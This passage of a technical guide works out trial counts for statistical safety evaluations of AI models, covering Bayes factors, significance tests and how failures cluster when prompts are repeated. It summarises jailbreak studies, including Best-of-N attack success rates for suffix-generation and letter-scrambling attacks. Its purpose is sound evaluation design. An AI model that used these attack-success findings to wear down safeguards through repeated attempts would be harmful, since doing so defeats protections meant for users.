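| 2 | 337–428 | 76.1% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 429–520 | 83.0% | 73.6% |
| 4 | 521–612 | 87.7% | 80.5% |

The chance first exceeds 80% at 429 trials but stays above 80% only from 521 trials on. The binomial test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI services that secretly swap one model for another, has the same problem. The paper defines a "stable budget" as the smallest number of trials at which the power target is met both there and at every larger number, which in this case is 521. Kelter (2026), in *Package 'bfbin2arm'*, documents a similar check on whether a design stays adequate as the sample grows.

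The planner can do the whole calculation in a few lines of R:

```r
n     <- 521
limit <- floor((n*log(0.995/0.98) - log(10)) / log(0.02*0.995/(0.005*0.98)))
pbinom(limit, n, 0.005)   # a 0.5% system passes: 0.877
pbinom(limit, n, 0.02)    # a 2% system passes:   0.021
```

The sample-size function in the bfpwr package, *nbinbf01*, takes one tested rate and a beta prior, so it is less convenient for comparing two exact rates.

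Before settling on 521 trials, the planner should look at every verdict, including the ones for systems that match neither hypothesis.

| True failure rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 98.9% | 1.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 87.7% | 11.8% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 40.3% | 44.1% | 15.5% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 16.1% | 81.8% |

The plan works well at the two failure rates it was designed for, but a system that fails 1% of the time could get any of the three verdicts and would pass two times in five. A planner who finds that unsatisfactory should choose an unacceptable rate below 2%, which will require more trials.

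Kelter and Pawel suggest that planners could also cap the probability of an inconclusive result. With 521 trials, that probability would stay within a 15% cap at a failure rate of 0.5% but slightly exceed it at 2%.

### Assuming that good systems beat the limit

The 521-trial plan is sized for the worst acceptable system, which fails 0.5% of the time. A planner might reasonably think that most acceptable systems fail less often. They could express this belief with a design prior that is uniform between 0 and 0.5%, so that acceptable systems fail 0.25% of the time on average. This changes only the predicted chance of a pass. The limits on failures stay the same because the Bayes factor still compares 0.5% with 2%.

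To average that chance over the prior, let $Y$ be the number of failures in $n+1$ trials at a rate of exactly 0.5%. If the plan allows $c$ failures, then

$$\text{average chance of a pass} = \frac{P(Y \ge 1) + P(Y \ge 2) + \dots + P(Y \ge c+1)}{0.005\,(n+1)}$$

For 337 trials and a limit of two failures, this is $(0.8163 + 0.5042 + 0.2399)/1.69$, or 92.3%.

The average first passes 80% at 244 trials, where it is 86%. It falls just below 80% at 315 trials and reaches 78% at 336. From 337 trials on, it stays above 80%, so 337 is the stable number. Using the prior reduces the number of trials needed by 184.

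The saving comes entirely from assuming that the system is probably better than the limit. With 337 trials, a system that fails 0.1% of trials passes the evaluation 99.5% of the time, and one that fails 0.25% passes 95% of the time. These cases raise the average chance of passing. A system that fails exactly 0.5% of trials passes only 76% of the time, which is below the target. The smaller evaluation is also worse at identifying bad systems. A system that fails 2% of trials passes 3.5% of the time instead of 2.1%, and receives a fail result 67% of the time instead of 82%.

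Whether to accept this depends on the planner's evidence that the system is better than the limit. A developer whose last three models all failed about 0.2% of the time has a decent argument for 337 trials. A developer with no such record is better off with 521, since a wrong guess usually leads to an inconclusive result and a second evaluation.

Planners who use significance tests make similar assumptions. For example, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for safety-related uses, considers a system whose true failure probability is around half the maximum allowed. This assumption is a design prior with all its weight on one failure rate.

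A design prior can also increase the number of trials, as it does in Kelter and Pawel's lung cancer example. The single value there, a 40% response rate, is well away from the 20% cut-off, so planning around it is optimistic and spreading the prior out adds harder cases. Planning around a single value is cautious here because a 0.5% failure rate is already the hardest acceptable case, and spreading the prior over lower rates can only add easier ones.

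### Systems worse than 2%

The same reasoning applies to unacceptable systems. So far, the power to fail them has been calculated for a failure rate of exactly 2%, but many will have higher rates. If the planner's design prior for unacceptable systems is uniform between 2% and 4%, the power rises from 82% to 97% in the 521-trial plan and from 67% to 90% in the 337-trial plan.

With 337 trials, the average acceptable system has a 92% chance of passing, and the average unacceptable one has a 90% chance of failing. These averages don't show that 337 trials are enough, because a system at exactly 2% still avoids a fail one time in three, usually by getting an inconclusive result. This matters a great deal if the developer treats an inconclusive result as permission to go ahead, but it may not matter much if that result keeps the system unreleased.

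The width of the prior has a big effect. If the planner spreads it evenly over failure rates from 2% to 100%, an evaluation with only 32 trials looks excellent. Two failures are enough to fail a system, and the chance of seeing at least two averages 96% across unacceptable systems under this prior, though it is only 13% for a system with a 2% failure rate. The average is high because, as with the flat design prior discussed earlier, most of the weight is on systems that almost any test would catch.

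The planner could go further and use both ranges as analysis priors too, so that the Bayes factor compares "somewhere between 0 and 0.5%" with "somewhere between 2% and 4%". For a clean run, the Bayes factor becomes

$$\text{BF} = \frac{4\,(1 - 0.995^{\,n+1})}{0.98^{\,n+1} - 0.96^{\,n+1}}$$

With these ranges, the Bayes factor reaches 10 after 87 trials, compared with 152 for the two exact rates. Acceptable systems would pass the evaluation 81% of the time on average, so the plan seems to meet the target with a sixth of the trials, but a system that fails 2% of trials would also pass 17% of the time. The Bayes factor now compares typical good systems with typical bad ones, whose failure rates are further apart than 0.5% and 2%. A safety planner who cares about systems at exactly 2% should therefore keep the ranges out of the analysis or add a separate limit on false passes at 2%.

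### What a significance test would need

The natural significance test for this evaluation is the reversed one, with a 2% failure rate as the null hypothesis. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses much the same setup to certify language models. It tests whether the true failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold, so the significance level limits the risk of certifying an unreliable model.

The earlier calculation for a 5% test with 80% power gave 386 trials, with three failures allowed. This number is also stable, but barely, because the chance of a pass falls to a low of 80.5% at 455 trials before the limit rises to four failures.

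The Bayes-factor plan is therefore 135 trials larger, but the Bayesian method itself is not the reason. When the comparison is between two exact rates, each additional failure lowers the Bayes factor and raises the p-value against the 2% rate, so requiring a Bayes factor of at least 10 sets a maximum number of failures, as does requiring a p-value of at most 5%. With the same number of trials and the same maximum, the two methods make the same pass decision on every possible result.

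Neither method could get more information from the failure count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the standard result that, for a fixed number of independent trials, the most powerful test checks whether the failure count is below a cut-off.

The two methods choose the cut-off differently. The significance test keeps the false-pass probability just under 5% at any number of trials. The Bayes-factor rule requires a Bayes factor of at least 10, which makes false passes rarer as the evaluation grows. At the smallest number of trials for each limit, the probability that a system with a 2% failure rate passes is 4.6% with 152 trials, 3.5% with 337 and 2.1% with 521. By 521 trials, the Bayes-factor rule is much stricter than the significance test. An evaluator who ran the significance test at the 2.14% level instead of the 5%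 level would also need 521 trials and would allow the same four failures.

All 135 extra trials come from the stricter standard, not from Bayesian reasoning, and the whole-number limits add to their number. If the planner wanted only the smallest number of trials that gives 80% power, the gap would be 43 trials, from 386 to 429. The other 92 are needed because the chance of a pass falls to 73.6% before the next limit, while in the 5% test it happens to fall no lower than 80.5%.

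The same thing happens in the dementia trial that Pawel and Held reanalysed, without the complication of whole numbers. The formula for a two-sided 5% significance test contains 1.96. Their formula for a Bayes factor of 10 with 80% power replaces this with $\sqrt{0.84^2 + 2\ln 10}$, or about 2.31, which accounts for the whole increase from 99 to 124 patients per group. A two-sided test at the 2.1% level would also have needed 124.

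Averaging over a design prior is the distinctively Bayesian part of the plan, but someone who will analyse the results with a significance test can do it too. Pawel and Held describe such mixtures as hybrid designs. The table below gives the stable number of trials for all four combinations.

| Required for a pass | Acceptable system fails exactly 0.5% of the time | Acceptable system is anywhere from 0 to 0.5% |
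|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level | 386 | 236 |
| Bayes factor of at least 10 | 521 | 337 |

Moving from the significance test to the Bayes factor adds 135 trials in one column and 101 in the other. Changing the assumption about good systems from the exact rate to the prior saves 150 or 184. Comparing 386 with 337 doesn't show that Bayesian methods are more efficient, because both the test and the assumption differ. The total is lower because the change in assumption saves more trials than the stricter standard adds.

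When more than two exact rates are involved, the methods can differ in more than where they put the cut-off. The 87-trial plan has a 17% probability of a false pass at a rate of 2%, while a 5% test of that rate would limit this probability to 5%. The Bayes factor can also support a fail, which the 5% test cannot.

### Trimming the number of trials

Small changes to the targets can save many trials. Howman (2013), in *A discussion of an issue relating to sample sizes*, advises planners of early drug trials to look for these savings, for instance by slightly relaxing the error limit or the power. In the significance test here, accepting 79.3% power instead of the 80% target reduces the plan from 386 trials to 313. The 73 extra trials would raise the chance of passing a 0.5% system to 87%, but a planner who is content with about 80% can do without them.

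The Bayes-factor plan has no equally good reduction in trials. Dropping from 521 trials to 429 still meets the target for passing acceptable systems if the number of trials is certain, but it lowers the chance of failing a 2% system from 82% to 75%.

Another option is to let chance decide borderline cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* uses a test that passes a system with fewer failures than the cut-off, and passes a system exactly at the cut-off with a fixed probability. This uses the whole 5% error allowance and removes the zigzag, because an evaluator running a larger test can always ignore the extra trials. In this example, it reduces the significance test from 386 trials to 338. A system passes if it fails at most two trials, and has a 27% chance of passing if it fails exactly three.

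Hutson (2025), in *Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials*, gets a similar result by adding a random number to the count before comparing it with the cut-off. In a lung cancer trial designed to distinguish response rates of 20% and 40%, this lowers the required number of patients from 35 to 32. The random number is so small that it affects the decision only when the count is right at the cut-off, where it works like a weighted coin toss.

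The random step saves 48 trials, but it would be hard to defend releasing one AI system and holding back another when both had three failures in 338 trials. A developer could also rerun the random step until it gave a pass. For these reasons, the extra trials seem worth running.

### The plans side by side

The table lists the plans discussed above. "Stable" means the 80% target also holds for every larger number of trials, and "on average" means the target applies to the average over acceptable rates from 0 to 0.5%. The probabilities in the last four columns are for systems with a rate of exactly 0.5% or 2%, regardless of the prior used for planning. The significance tests have no fail verdict.

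| Rule | Trials | Pass with | Fail with | 0.5% system passes | 2% system passes (false pass) | 2% system fails | 0.5% system fails (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor of 10, clean run | 152 | 0 | 4 or more | 47% | 4.6% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Bayes factor of 10, first to reach 80% | 429 | 0–3 | 7 or more | 83% | 2.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
| Bayes factor of 10, stable | 521 | 0–4 | 8 or more | 88% | 2.1% | 82% | 0.5% |
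| Bayes factor of 10, stable on average | 337 | 0–2 | 6 or more | 76% | 3.5% | 67% | 0.8% |
| Bayes factor of 10 with ranges in the analysis, first to reach 80% on average | 87 | 0 | 2 or more | 65% | 17% | 52% | 7% |
| 5% significance test, stable | 386 | 0–3 | – | 87% | 5.0% | – | – |
| 5% significance test, stable on average | 236 | 0–1 | – | 67% | 4.9% | – | – |
| 5% significance test with a random step | 338 | 0–2, and 3 with probability 27% | – | 80% | 5.0% | – | – |

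## How failures cluster by prompt

So far, every trial has used a new prompt drawn at random, which makes the trials independent. Real evaluations often run each prompt several times, or use many prompts written from one template, and trials that share a prompt or template tend to fail together. Published data on two small models suggest that five responses to one prompt provide about as much information about the overall failure rate as 1.5 to 2 independent trials.

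### Two sources of dependence

The first source of clustering is repeated sampling from the same prompt. A model refuses some harmful requests almost every time and often complies with others, so the outcome of a trial depends heavily on the prompt.

The second source of clustering is shared wording. Fifty harmful requests that use the same role-play story tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur notes that benchmark writers generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, has 5,694 prompts but only 314 intent labels, or about 18 prompts per label.

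### Intra-cluster correlation and the beta-binomial model

Suppose each prompt $i$ has its own failure rate $p_i$, and these rates average $p$ across prompts. The *intra-cluster correlation*, $\rho$, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials of the same prompt:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

If all prompts have the same failure rate, $\rho$ is 0 and the trials are independent. If every prompt either always fails or never fails, $\rho$ is 1 and repeating a prompt adds no information. After one response to a prompt has failed, the next fails with probability $p + \rho(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average failure rate. That probability is 51% when $p$ is 2% and $\rho$ is 0.5.

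The *beta-binomial model* assumes that the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters

$$a = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

Earlier, a beta distribution described the planner's uncertainty about a single rate. Here it describes real differences between prompts. The probability of $k$ failures in $m$ responses to one prompt is the predictive distribution given earlier, without the cut-offs:

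$$P(k) = \binom{m}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\; b+m-k)}{B(a,b)}$$

A system that fails 2% of the time has a 1.8% chance of getting through 200 independent trials without a failure. If the 200 trials are instead five responses to each of 40 prompts, and $\rho$ is 0.5, then under the model each prompt has a 95.5% chance of producing no failures. The chance of no failures across all 40 prompts is $0.955^{40}$, or about 16%, so this unacceptable system is about nine times as likely to show no failures as it would be if the trials were independent.

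The *design effect* is a quicker way to see the loss of information. With $m$ responses per prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the failure count by

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The *effective sample size* is the number of trials divided by the design effect. In the example, the design effect is 3, so 200 responses are equivalent to about 67 independent trials. Responses to a single prompt are never equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent trials (two in this example), however many the evaluator collects.

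Kaur warns against using the effective sample size in a binomial formula as if it were the actual number of trials. In the example, doing so gives a 26% chance of a clean run instead of 16%, because the design effect corrects only the variance of the distribution.

Clustering by prompt doesn't matter if the evaluator draws the prompts independently and runs each one once, since the design effect is then 1. It also matters differently if the evaluator cares only about the exact prompts in a benchmark, not the wider population of similar prompts.

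### What repeated sampling has found

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) report the largest relevant experiment in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran all 5,694 AIRBench prompts on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, first with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. An AI judge labelled each response.

| | Qwen, 5 responses | Qwen, 150 responses | Gemma, 5 responses | Gemma, 150 responses |
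|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The extra responses hardly changed the average failure rate, but they revealed many more prompts that could produce a failure. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen did not fail in the first run, 790 produced a failure in the second. The differences between prompts were stable, since Qwen failed again on 764 of the 771 prompts on which it had failed in the first run. If Qwen had failed at the average rate on every prompt, it would have failed at least once in 150 responses on practically all 5,694.

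*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with four models, fewer prompts, and three responses per prompt at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's word choices least random. On average, 14.4% of responses failed, but 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures. If each response had failed independently at that average rate, about 63% would have had none.

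Broadwater also argues that evaluations with few responses per prompt systematically underestimate risk. They miss prompts that fail only occasionally, but they don't bias the average failure rate, as the AIRBench figures show. In a longer paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Gemma scores 0.978 out of 1 with three responses per prompt but fails 19.5% of the time with 100. Under the paper's scoring rules, that failure rate would give an average score of about 0.88. The gap between 0.978 and 0.88 is too large to be chance, so the responses were probably graded or combined differently in the two cases.

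Temperature had no consistent effect on the average failure rate in that paper. Gemma's rate rose from 5.5% to 7.6% between temperatures 0 and 1 on a calibration set, while GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3% between temperatures 0 and 0.8 on the main prompts.

Temperature more clearly affects how much responses to the same prompt differ. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts on four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, and labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across each model's 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed changed the label for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. This suggests $\rho$ is lower at high temperatures, so a planner should estimate it at the temperature the evaluation will use.

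Part of this variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical responses to each of 643 prompts, and the judge labelled them inconsistently for only one prompt. For Qwen 2.5, the judge was inconsistent on 9 of 154 such prompts.

### Estimating ρ from published counts

An evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from two published numbers: the average failure rate and the share of prompts with no failures. Under the beta-binomial model, the probability that a prompt has no failures in $m$ responses is

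$$P(0) = \prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

For Qwen's first run, $m$ is 5, $p$ is 7.50%, and 4,923 of the 5,694 prompts, or 86.5%, had no failures. That share would have been 67.7% if $\rho$ were 0 and 92.5% if $\rho$ were 1. Solving the equation numerically gives a $\rho$ of 0.63. The table gives $\rho$ for the other published counts, estimated the same way, with approximate 95% intervals that treat the prompts as independent. The intervals are probably too narrow, because many prompts share an intent.

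| Data | Responses per prompt | Average failure rate | Estimated ρ | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIRBench | 5 | 7.50% | 0.63 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Qwen, AIRBench | 150 | 7.54% | 0.60 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Gemma, AIRBench | 5 | 0.63% | 0.48 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Gemma, AIRBench | 150 | 0.63% | 0.37 | 0.31–0.42 |
| Qwen, StrongREJECT | 25 | 6.2% | 0.58 | 0.47–0.68 |
| Broadwater, four models combined | 3 | 14.4% | 0.79 | roughly 0.7–0.9 |

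The StrongREJECT row uses Broadwater and Broadwater's results from tests without a safety instruction, where 57 of 313 prompts failed at least once. With a short safety instruction, only six prompts failed, which is too few for a useful estimate. The last row combines four models, one of which failed 31.9% of the time while the others failed 7–11% of the time. Those differences slightly inflate the estimate.

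These values are high compared with the $\rho$ of 0.1 that Kaur's illustrations use for prompts that share a template, but they are in line with repeated runs on coding problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran AI models five times on each of 99 such problems and found a median correlation of 0.74 or 0.77, depending on the instructions.

Larsen's paper doesn't report enough to add a row to the table. It gives the share of prompts whose label changed, but the figures for a simple pass-or-fail label combine all four models and all temperatures. Larsen has released the data, so an evaluator could calculate $\rho$ from them. Broadwater's longer paper gives average failure rates but shows the share of prompts without failures only in a chart. The Claude 2 model card leaves out the number of harmful responses, so an evaluator can't estimate $\rho$ from it either.

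### Many attempts on one prompt

An attacker can keep trying the same request until the model gives in. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta model to predict how often this works. Their method, SABER, estimates $a$ and $b$ from a limited number of attempts per request, then calculates the share of requests that would succeed at least once in $N$ attempts:

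$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to $N^{-a}$, so $a$ controls how quickly repeated attempts succeed. A small $a$ means that many requests have success rates very close to zero and take many attempts to succeed.

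Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to find the true success rates, then gave SABER only 100 of the attempts per request. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

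Their fitted parameters also give $\rho$, which equals $1/(a+b+1)$. Where two values appear below, the judges led to different estimates.

| Attack | Target model | Average success per attempt | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suffix generator (ADV-LLM) | GPT-4.1-mini | 23–27% | 0.61–0.63 |
| Trained suffix generator (ADV-LLM) | Llama 3.1 8B | 57–68% | 0.32–0.36 |
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 13–15% | 0.28–0.29 |
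| Random changes to letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 3–5% | 0.06 |
| Trained prompt rewriter (Jailbreak-R1) | GPT-4.1-mini | 15–20% | 0.17 |
| Trained prompt rewriter (Jailbreak-R1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 6–10% | 0.11–0.14 |

With 159 requests, the larger values of $\rho$ have a sampling error of about 0.05 in either direction. Most are still well below the AIRBench estimates. A likely reason is that these attacks rewrite the request on each attempt and the target models ran at temperature 1, whereas Broadwater and Broadwater repeated the same wording at temperature 0.2. A planner therefore can't assume that $\rho$ from one kind of evaluation applies to another.

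The first and third rows show why $\rho$ matters for comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the suffix generator succeeds more often per attempt than random letter changes, but by 15 attempts the letter changes have succeeded on more requests. After 1,000 attempts, letter changes have succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffix generator on 75% (by one judge's labels). The suffix generator works very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, while letter changes have a modest chance of success on more requests. An evaluator who counts each attempt as a trial will therefore rank the two attacks differently from one who counts a campaign of 1,000 attempts as a trial.

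Feng and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed number of attempts among prompts to estimate the beta distribution. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, they estimated $a$ most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts, and $b$ with about five attempts on each of 2,000. A pilot to estimate $\rho$ should therefore use many prompts and only a few attempts on each.

### Prompts that never fail

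A beta distribution gives no prompt a failure rate of exactly zero, so under this model every prompt would eventually fail. That seems wrong for a prompt that a filter always blocks, but the distribution can put failure rates very close to zero. The one fitted to Qwen's first run puts about 63% of prompts below one failure in 10,000 responses, and about half below one in a million.

The second AIRBench run tests the fit. The beta model, fitted to the first five responses per prompt, predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 responses from Qwen, and 1,554 did. For Gemma, it predicts about 210, but 290 failed at least once, so the beta model underestimated how many prompts fail occasionally.

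Judging errors could explain much of the Gemma gap. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 80 extra prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 responses. Broadwater and Broadwater compared the judge with a human on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 80%. The human disagreed with the judge on about a fifth of the responses it had marked as failures.

Asking the same judge again may not help much, because its errors cluster too. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), correlations between repeated AI ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

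Feng and colleagues tested the fit of the beta distribution more formally. It passed in nine of twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, clearly failed in two and was borderline in one. They attribute the poor fits to borderline p-values or too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. With only 159 requests, the tests could have missed smaller departures from the beta distribution.

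The paper suggests adding a separate group, with a success rate of exactly zero, to account for requests that never succeed. If this group makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the requests, the share that eventually succeeds levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of climbing to 100%.

The AIRBench data can't show whether some prompts have a failure rate of exactly zero, because 150 responses per prompt are too few to distinguish zero from one in a million. The difference hardly matters for an evaluation with five responses per prompt, but it greatly affects predictions about heavy use. The beta model fitted to Qwen's first run predicts that about half the prompts would have failed at least once after a million responses each. If enough prompts have a rate of zero, that share could stay close to the 27% that failed within 150 responses.

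### Clustering across similar prompts

There is less evidence on the second source of dependence, shared wording, but it also suggests that failures cluster. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-response results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the longer run. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. Because neither method used results from prompts with the same intent label, failures must cluster among similar prompts even when their labels differ. The effect was weaker for Gemma, where the top 10% contained 18.7% of the later failures.

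Larsen found that unstable requests, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 runs gave the same label, clustered by topic. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright requests could therefore have a very different failure rate from one with few, even if both had the same number of prompts.

Neither paper reports a correlation for prompts that share a template, and Kaur's value of 0.1 is an illustration, not a measurement. Even a correlation that small can matter, because a template can cover many prompts. Suppose a template has $g$ prompts with $m$ responses each. If $\rho_1$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt and $\rho_2$ the correlation between responses to different prompts from the template, the design effect is

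$$1 + (m-1)\rho_1 + m(g-1)\rho_2$$

With ten prompts, five responses each, a $\rho_1$ of 0.6 and a $\rho_2$ of 0.1, the design effect is 7.9, so the 50 responses provide about as much information as six independent trials. One response to each of 50 different prompts from the same template would increase the equivalent number of independent trials to only about eight.

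## Recalculating the number of trials for clustered failures

The 521-trial plan from the worked example still holds if every trial uses a new, independently drawn prompt. If the evaluator instead collects ten responses per prompt, and the intra-cluster correlation ρ is 0.5, the plan requires 1,800 responses from 180 prompts. The planner needs a good estimate of ρ, because if the assumed value is too low, a system that fails 2% of the time can pass in nearly a third of evaluations.

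### One response per prompt

Suppose the evaluator draws each prompt at random from a large pool and runs it once. Prompt $i$ has its own failure rate $p_i$, and these rates average $p$ over the pool, so each trial fails with probability $p$. Separate draws are independent, so the number of failures in $n$ trials is exactly binomial, however much the prompts differ. A system that always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest produces the same distribution of failure counts as one that fails 2% of the time on every prompt. The method of Kelter and Pawel therefore applies unchanged.

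This requires independent prompts as well as one response per prompt. If a benchmark has 500 prompts written from 50 templates, running each prompt once still gives clustered results. The evaluator could use one prompt from each template, which leaves only 50 trials, or treat each template as a cluster and use the methods below.

The calculation also changes if the question concerns a fixed list of prompts and nothing beyond it. The evaluator no longer draws prompts at random, so the only randomness left is in the responses. With one response per prompt, the variance of the failure count is

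$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = n\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

where $p$ and $\rho$ now describe the prompts on the list. With a ρ of 0.5, this is half the binomial variance. In the extreme case, a system always fails on 10 of 500 prompts and never on the others. Every run then gives exactly ten failures, whereas the binomial distribution has a standard deviation of about three. The 521-trial plan remains safe for a fixed list, because the smaller variation can only make its correct verdicts more likely at average rates of 0.5% and 2%.

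The evaluator can't claim the extra precision without repeating some prompts, though. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a fixed list of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score. But those single-run results could also come from a system whose runs often disagree, so a valid confidence interval has to stay wide. Repeating a random subset of tasks shows how often runs disagree.

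### The same total can mean opposite things

When each prompt gets several responses, the Bayes factor depends on how the failures are spread across prompts as well as on their total number. For example, an evaluation might have 180 prompts with ten responses each, a ρ of 0.5, and ten failures in total. If one prompt produced all ten failures, the Bayes factor is about 660 in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 2% rate. If ten prompts produced one failure each, it is about 1/370, which is strong evidence for the 2% rate. An evaluator who treated the 1,800 responses as independent would get a Bayes factor of about 600,000 in both cases.

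Repeated failures on the same prompt add almost no evidence, because one failure makes further failures on that prompt likely under either hypothesis. Under the beta-binomial model, a prompt that fails once in ten responses multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.261, and a prompt that fails all ten times multiplies it by 0.240.

Root-finding for independent trials searches for one critical count, the largest total number of failures at which the system still passes. Clustered data have no such count because the Bayes factor depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. The planner can either reduce each prompt to a simpler score or work with the full set of failure counts.

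### Counting the prompts that fail

The simplest remedy is to record whether each prompt produced any failure in its $m$ responses. Each prompt then becomes one pass-or-fail trial, and because the prompts are independent, the number of failed prompts is binomial.

The planner has to convert the two failure rates per response into rates per prompt. The chance that a prompt has no failures comes from the beta-binomial formula given earlier. When ρ is 0.5, the parameters are $a = p$ and $b = 1-p$, and the formula for ten responses simplifies to

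$$P(0) = \prod_{j=1}^{10}\left(1 - \frac{p}{j}\right)$$

This equals 0.98544 for a failure rate of 0.5% and 0.94281 for 2%. A clean prompt therefore multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.98544/0.94281, or 1.0452. Reaching a Bayes factor of 10 takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.0452} = 52.1$$

clean prompts, which rounds up to 53 prompts and 530 responses. With one response per prompt, a clean run needs only 152.

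Before rounding, the clustered run needs 3.4 times as many responses. The design effect for ten responses and a ρ of 0.5 is 5.5, so it overstates the loss. When failures are rare, the formula for $P(0)$ gives

$$1 - P(0) \approx p\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) = 2.93\,p$$

The second response adds half as much as the first to the chance of catching a failure, the third adds a third as much, and so on. Ten responses are therefore worth 2.93 single-response trials, so matching a given number of single-response trials takes 10/2.93, or about 3.4, times as many responses. The design effect instead measures how much clustering increases the variance of the total number of failures. Repeated failures on the same prompt add to that variance, but once a run has one failure, further failures make no difference to whether it is clean.

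A plan that depends on seeing no failures is again unreliable. A system that fails 0.5% of the time fails at least once on 1.46% of prompts, so it has only a 46% chance of getting through 53 prompts without a failure. At a 2% failure rate, 5.72% of prompts fail at least once. Using 1.46% and 5.72% in the binomial calculation gives the following plans.

| Failed prompts allowed | Number of prompts | Chance that a 0.5% system passes, at the start of the range | At the end of the range |
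|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53–83 | 46.0% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 84–115 | 65.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 116–147 | 76.1% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 148–179 | 82.9% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 180–211 | 87.6% | 80.4% |

The chance of a pass stays above 80% with 180 or more prompts. At 180 prompts, a system with a 2% failure rate passes 2.1% of the time and fails 81% of the time, almost exactly as in the 521-trial plan.

This remedy depends on ρ only because the planner started from failure rates per response. A planner who cares about persistent users could instead set limits on the share of prompts that fail at least once in ten tries. The binomial method would then apply without any estimate of ρ, but the planner could not infer a precise failure rate per response from the verdict.

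### Other ways to recalculate

The planner can keep the total count and calculate its distribution correctly. The beta-binomial model gives the probability of zero to ten failures on one prompt. *Convolution* combines these probabilities to give the distribution of the total for two prompts, then three, and so on:

$$P_N(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} P_{N-1}(t-k)\,P_1(k)$$

A computer does this almost instantly. The planner then finds the largest total number of failures that gives a Bayes factor of at least 10. This is valid but wasteful, because it ignores how the failures are spread. With 180 prompts, a system with a 0.5% failure rate would pass about 64% of the time. Raising its chance of passing above 80% would take roughly 280 prompts.

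Another option is to use every prompt's count. The Bayes factor is then a product over the prompts:

$$\text{BF} = \prod_i \frac{P(k_i \mid a_s, b_s)}{P(k_i \mid a_u, b_u)}$$

The subscripts $s$ and $u$ mark the beta parameters for the acceptable and unacceptable rates. The planner can estimate power by simulation, drawing a separate failure rate for each prompt. This approach can also handle templates, unequal numbers of responses and uncertainty about ρ, but it requires extra programming and introduces some random error. In the running example it gains little, because a failed prompt counts nearly the same whether it failed once or ten times.

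The quickest way to adjust for clustering is to multiply the number of independent trials by the design effect. For the running example, 521 × 5.5 gives 2,866 responses, or 287 prompts. This is close to the number a planner needs when using the total count of failures, and about 60% more than the number needed when counting failed prompts.

| Method (ρ = 0.5) | Prompts | Responses | Main drawback |
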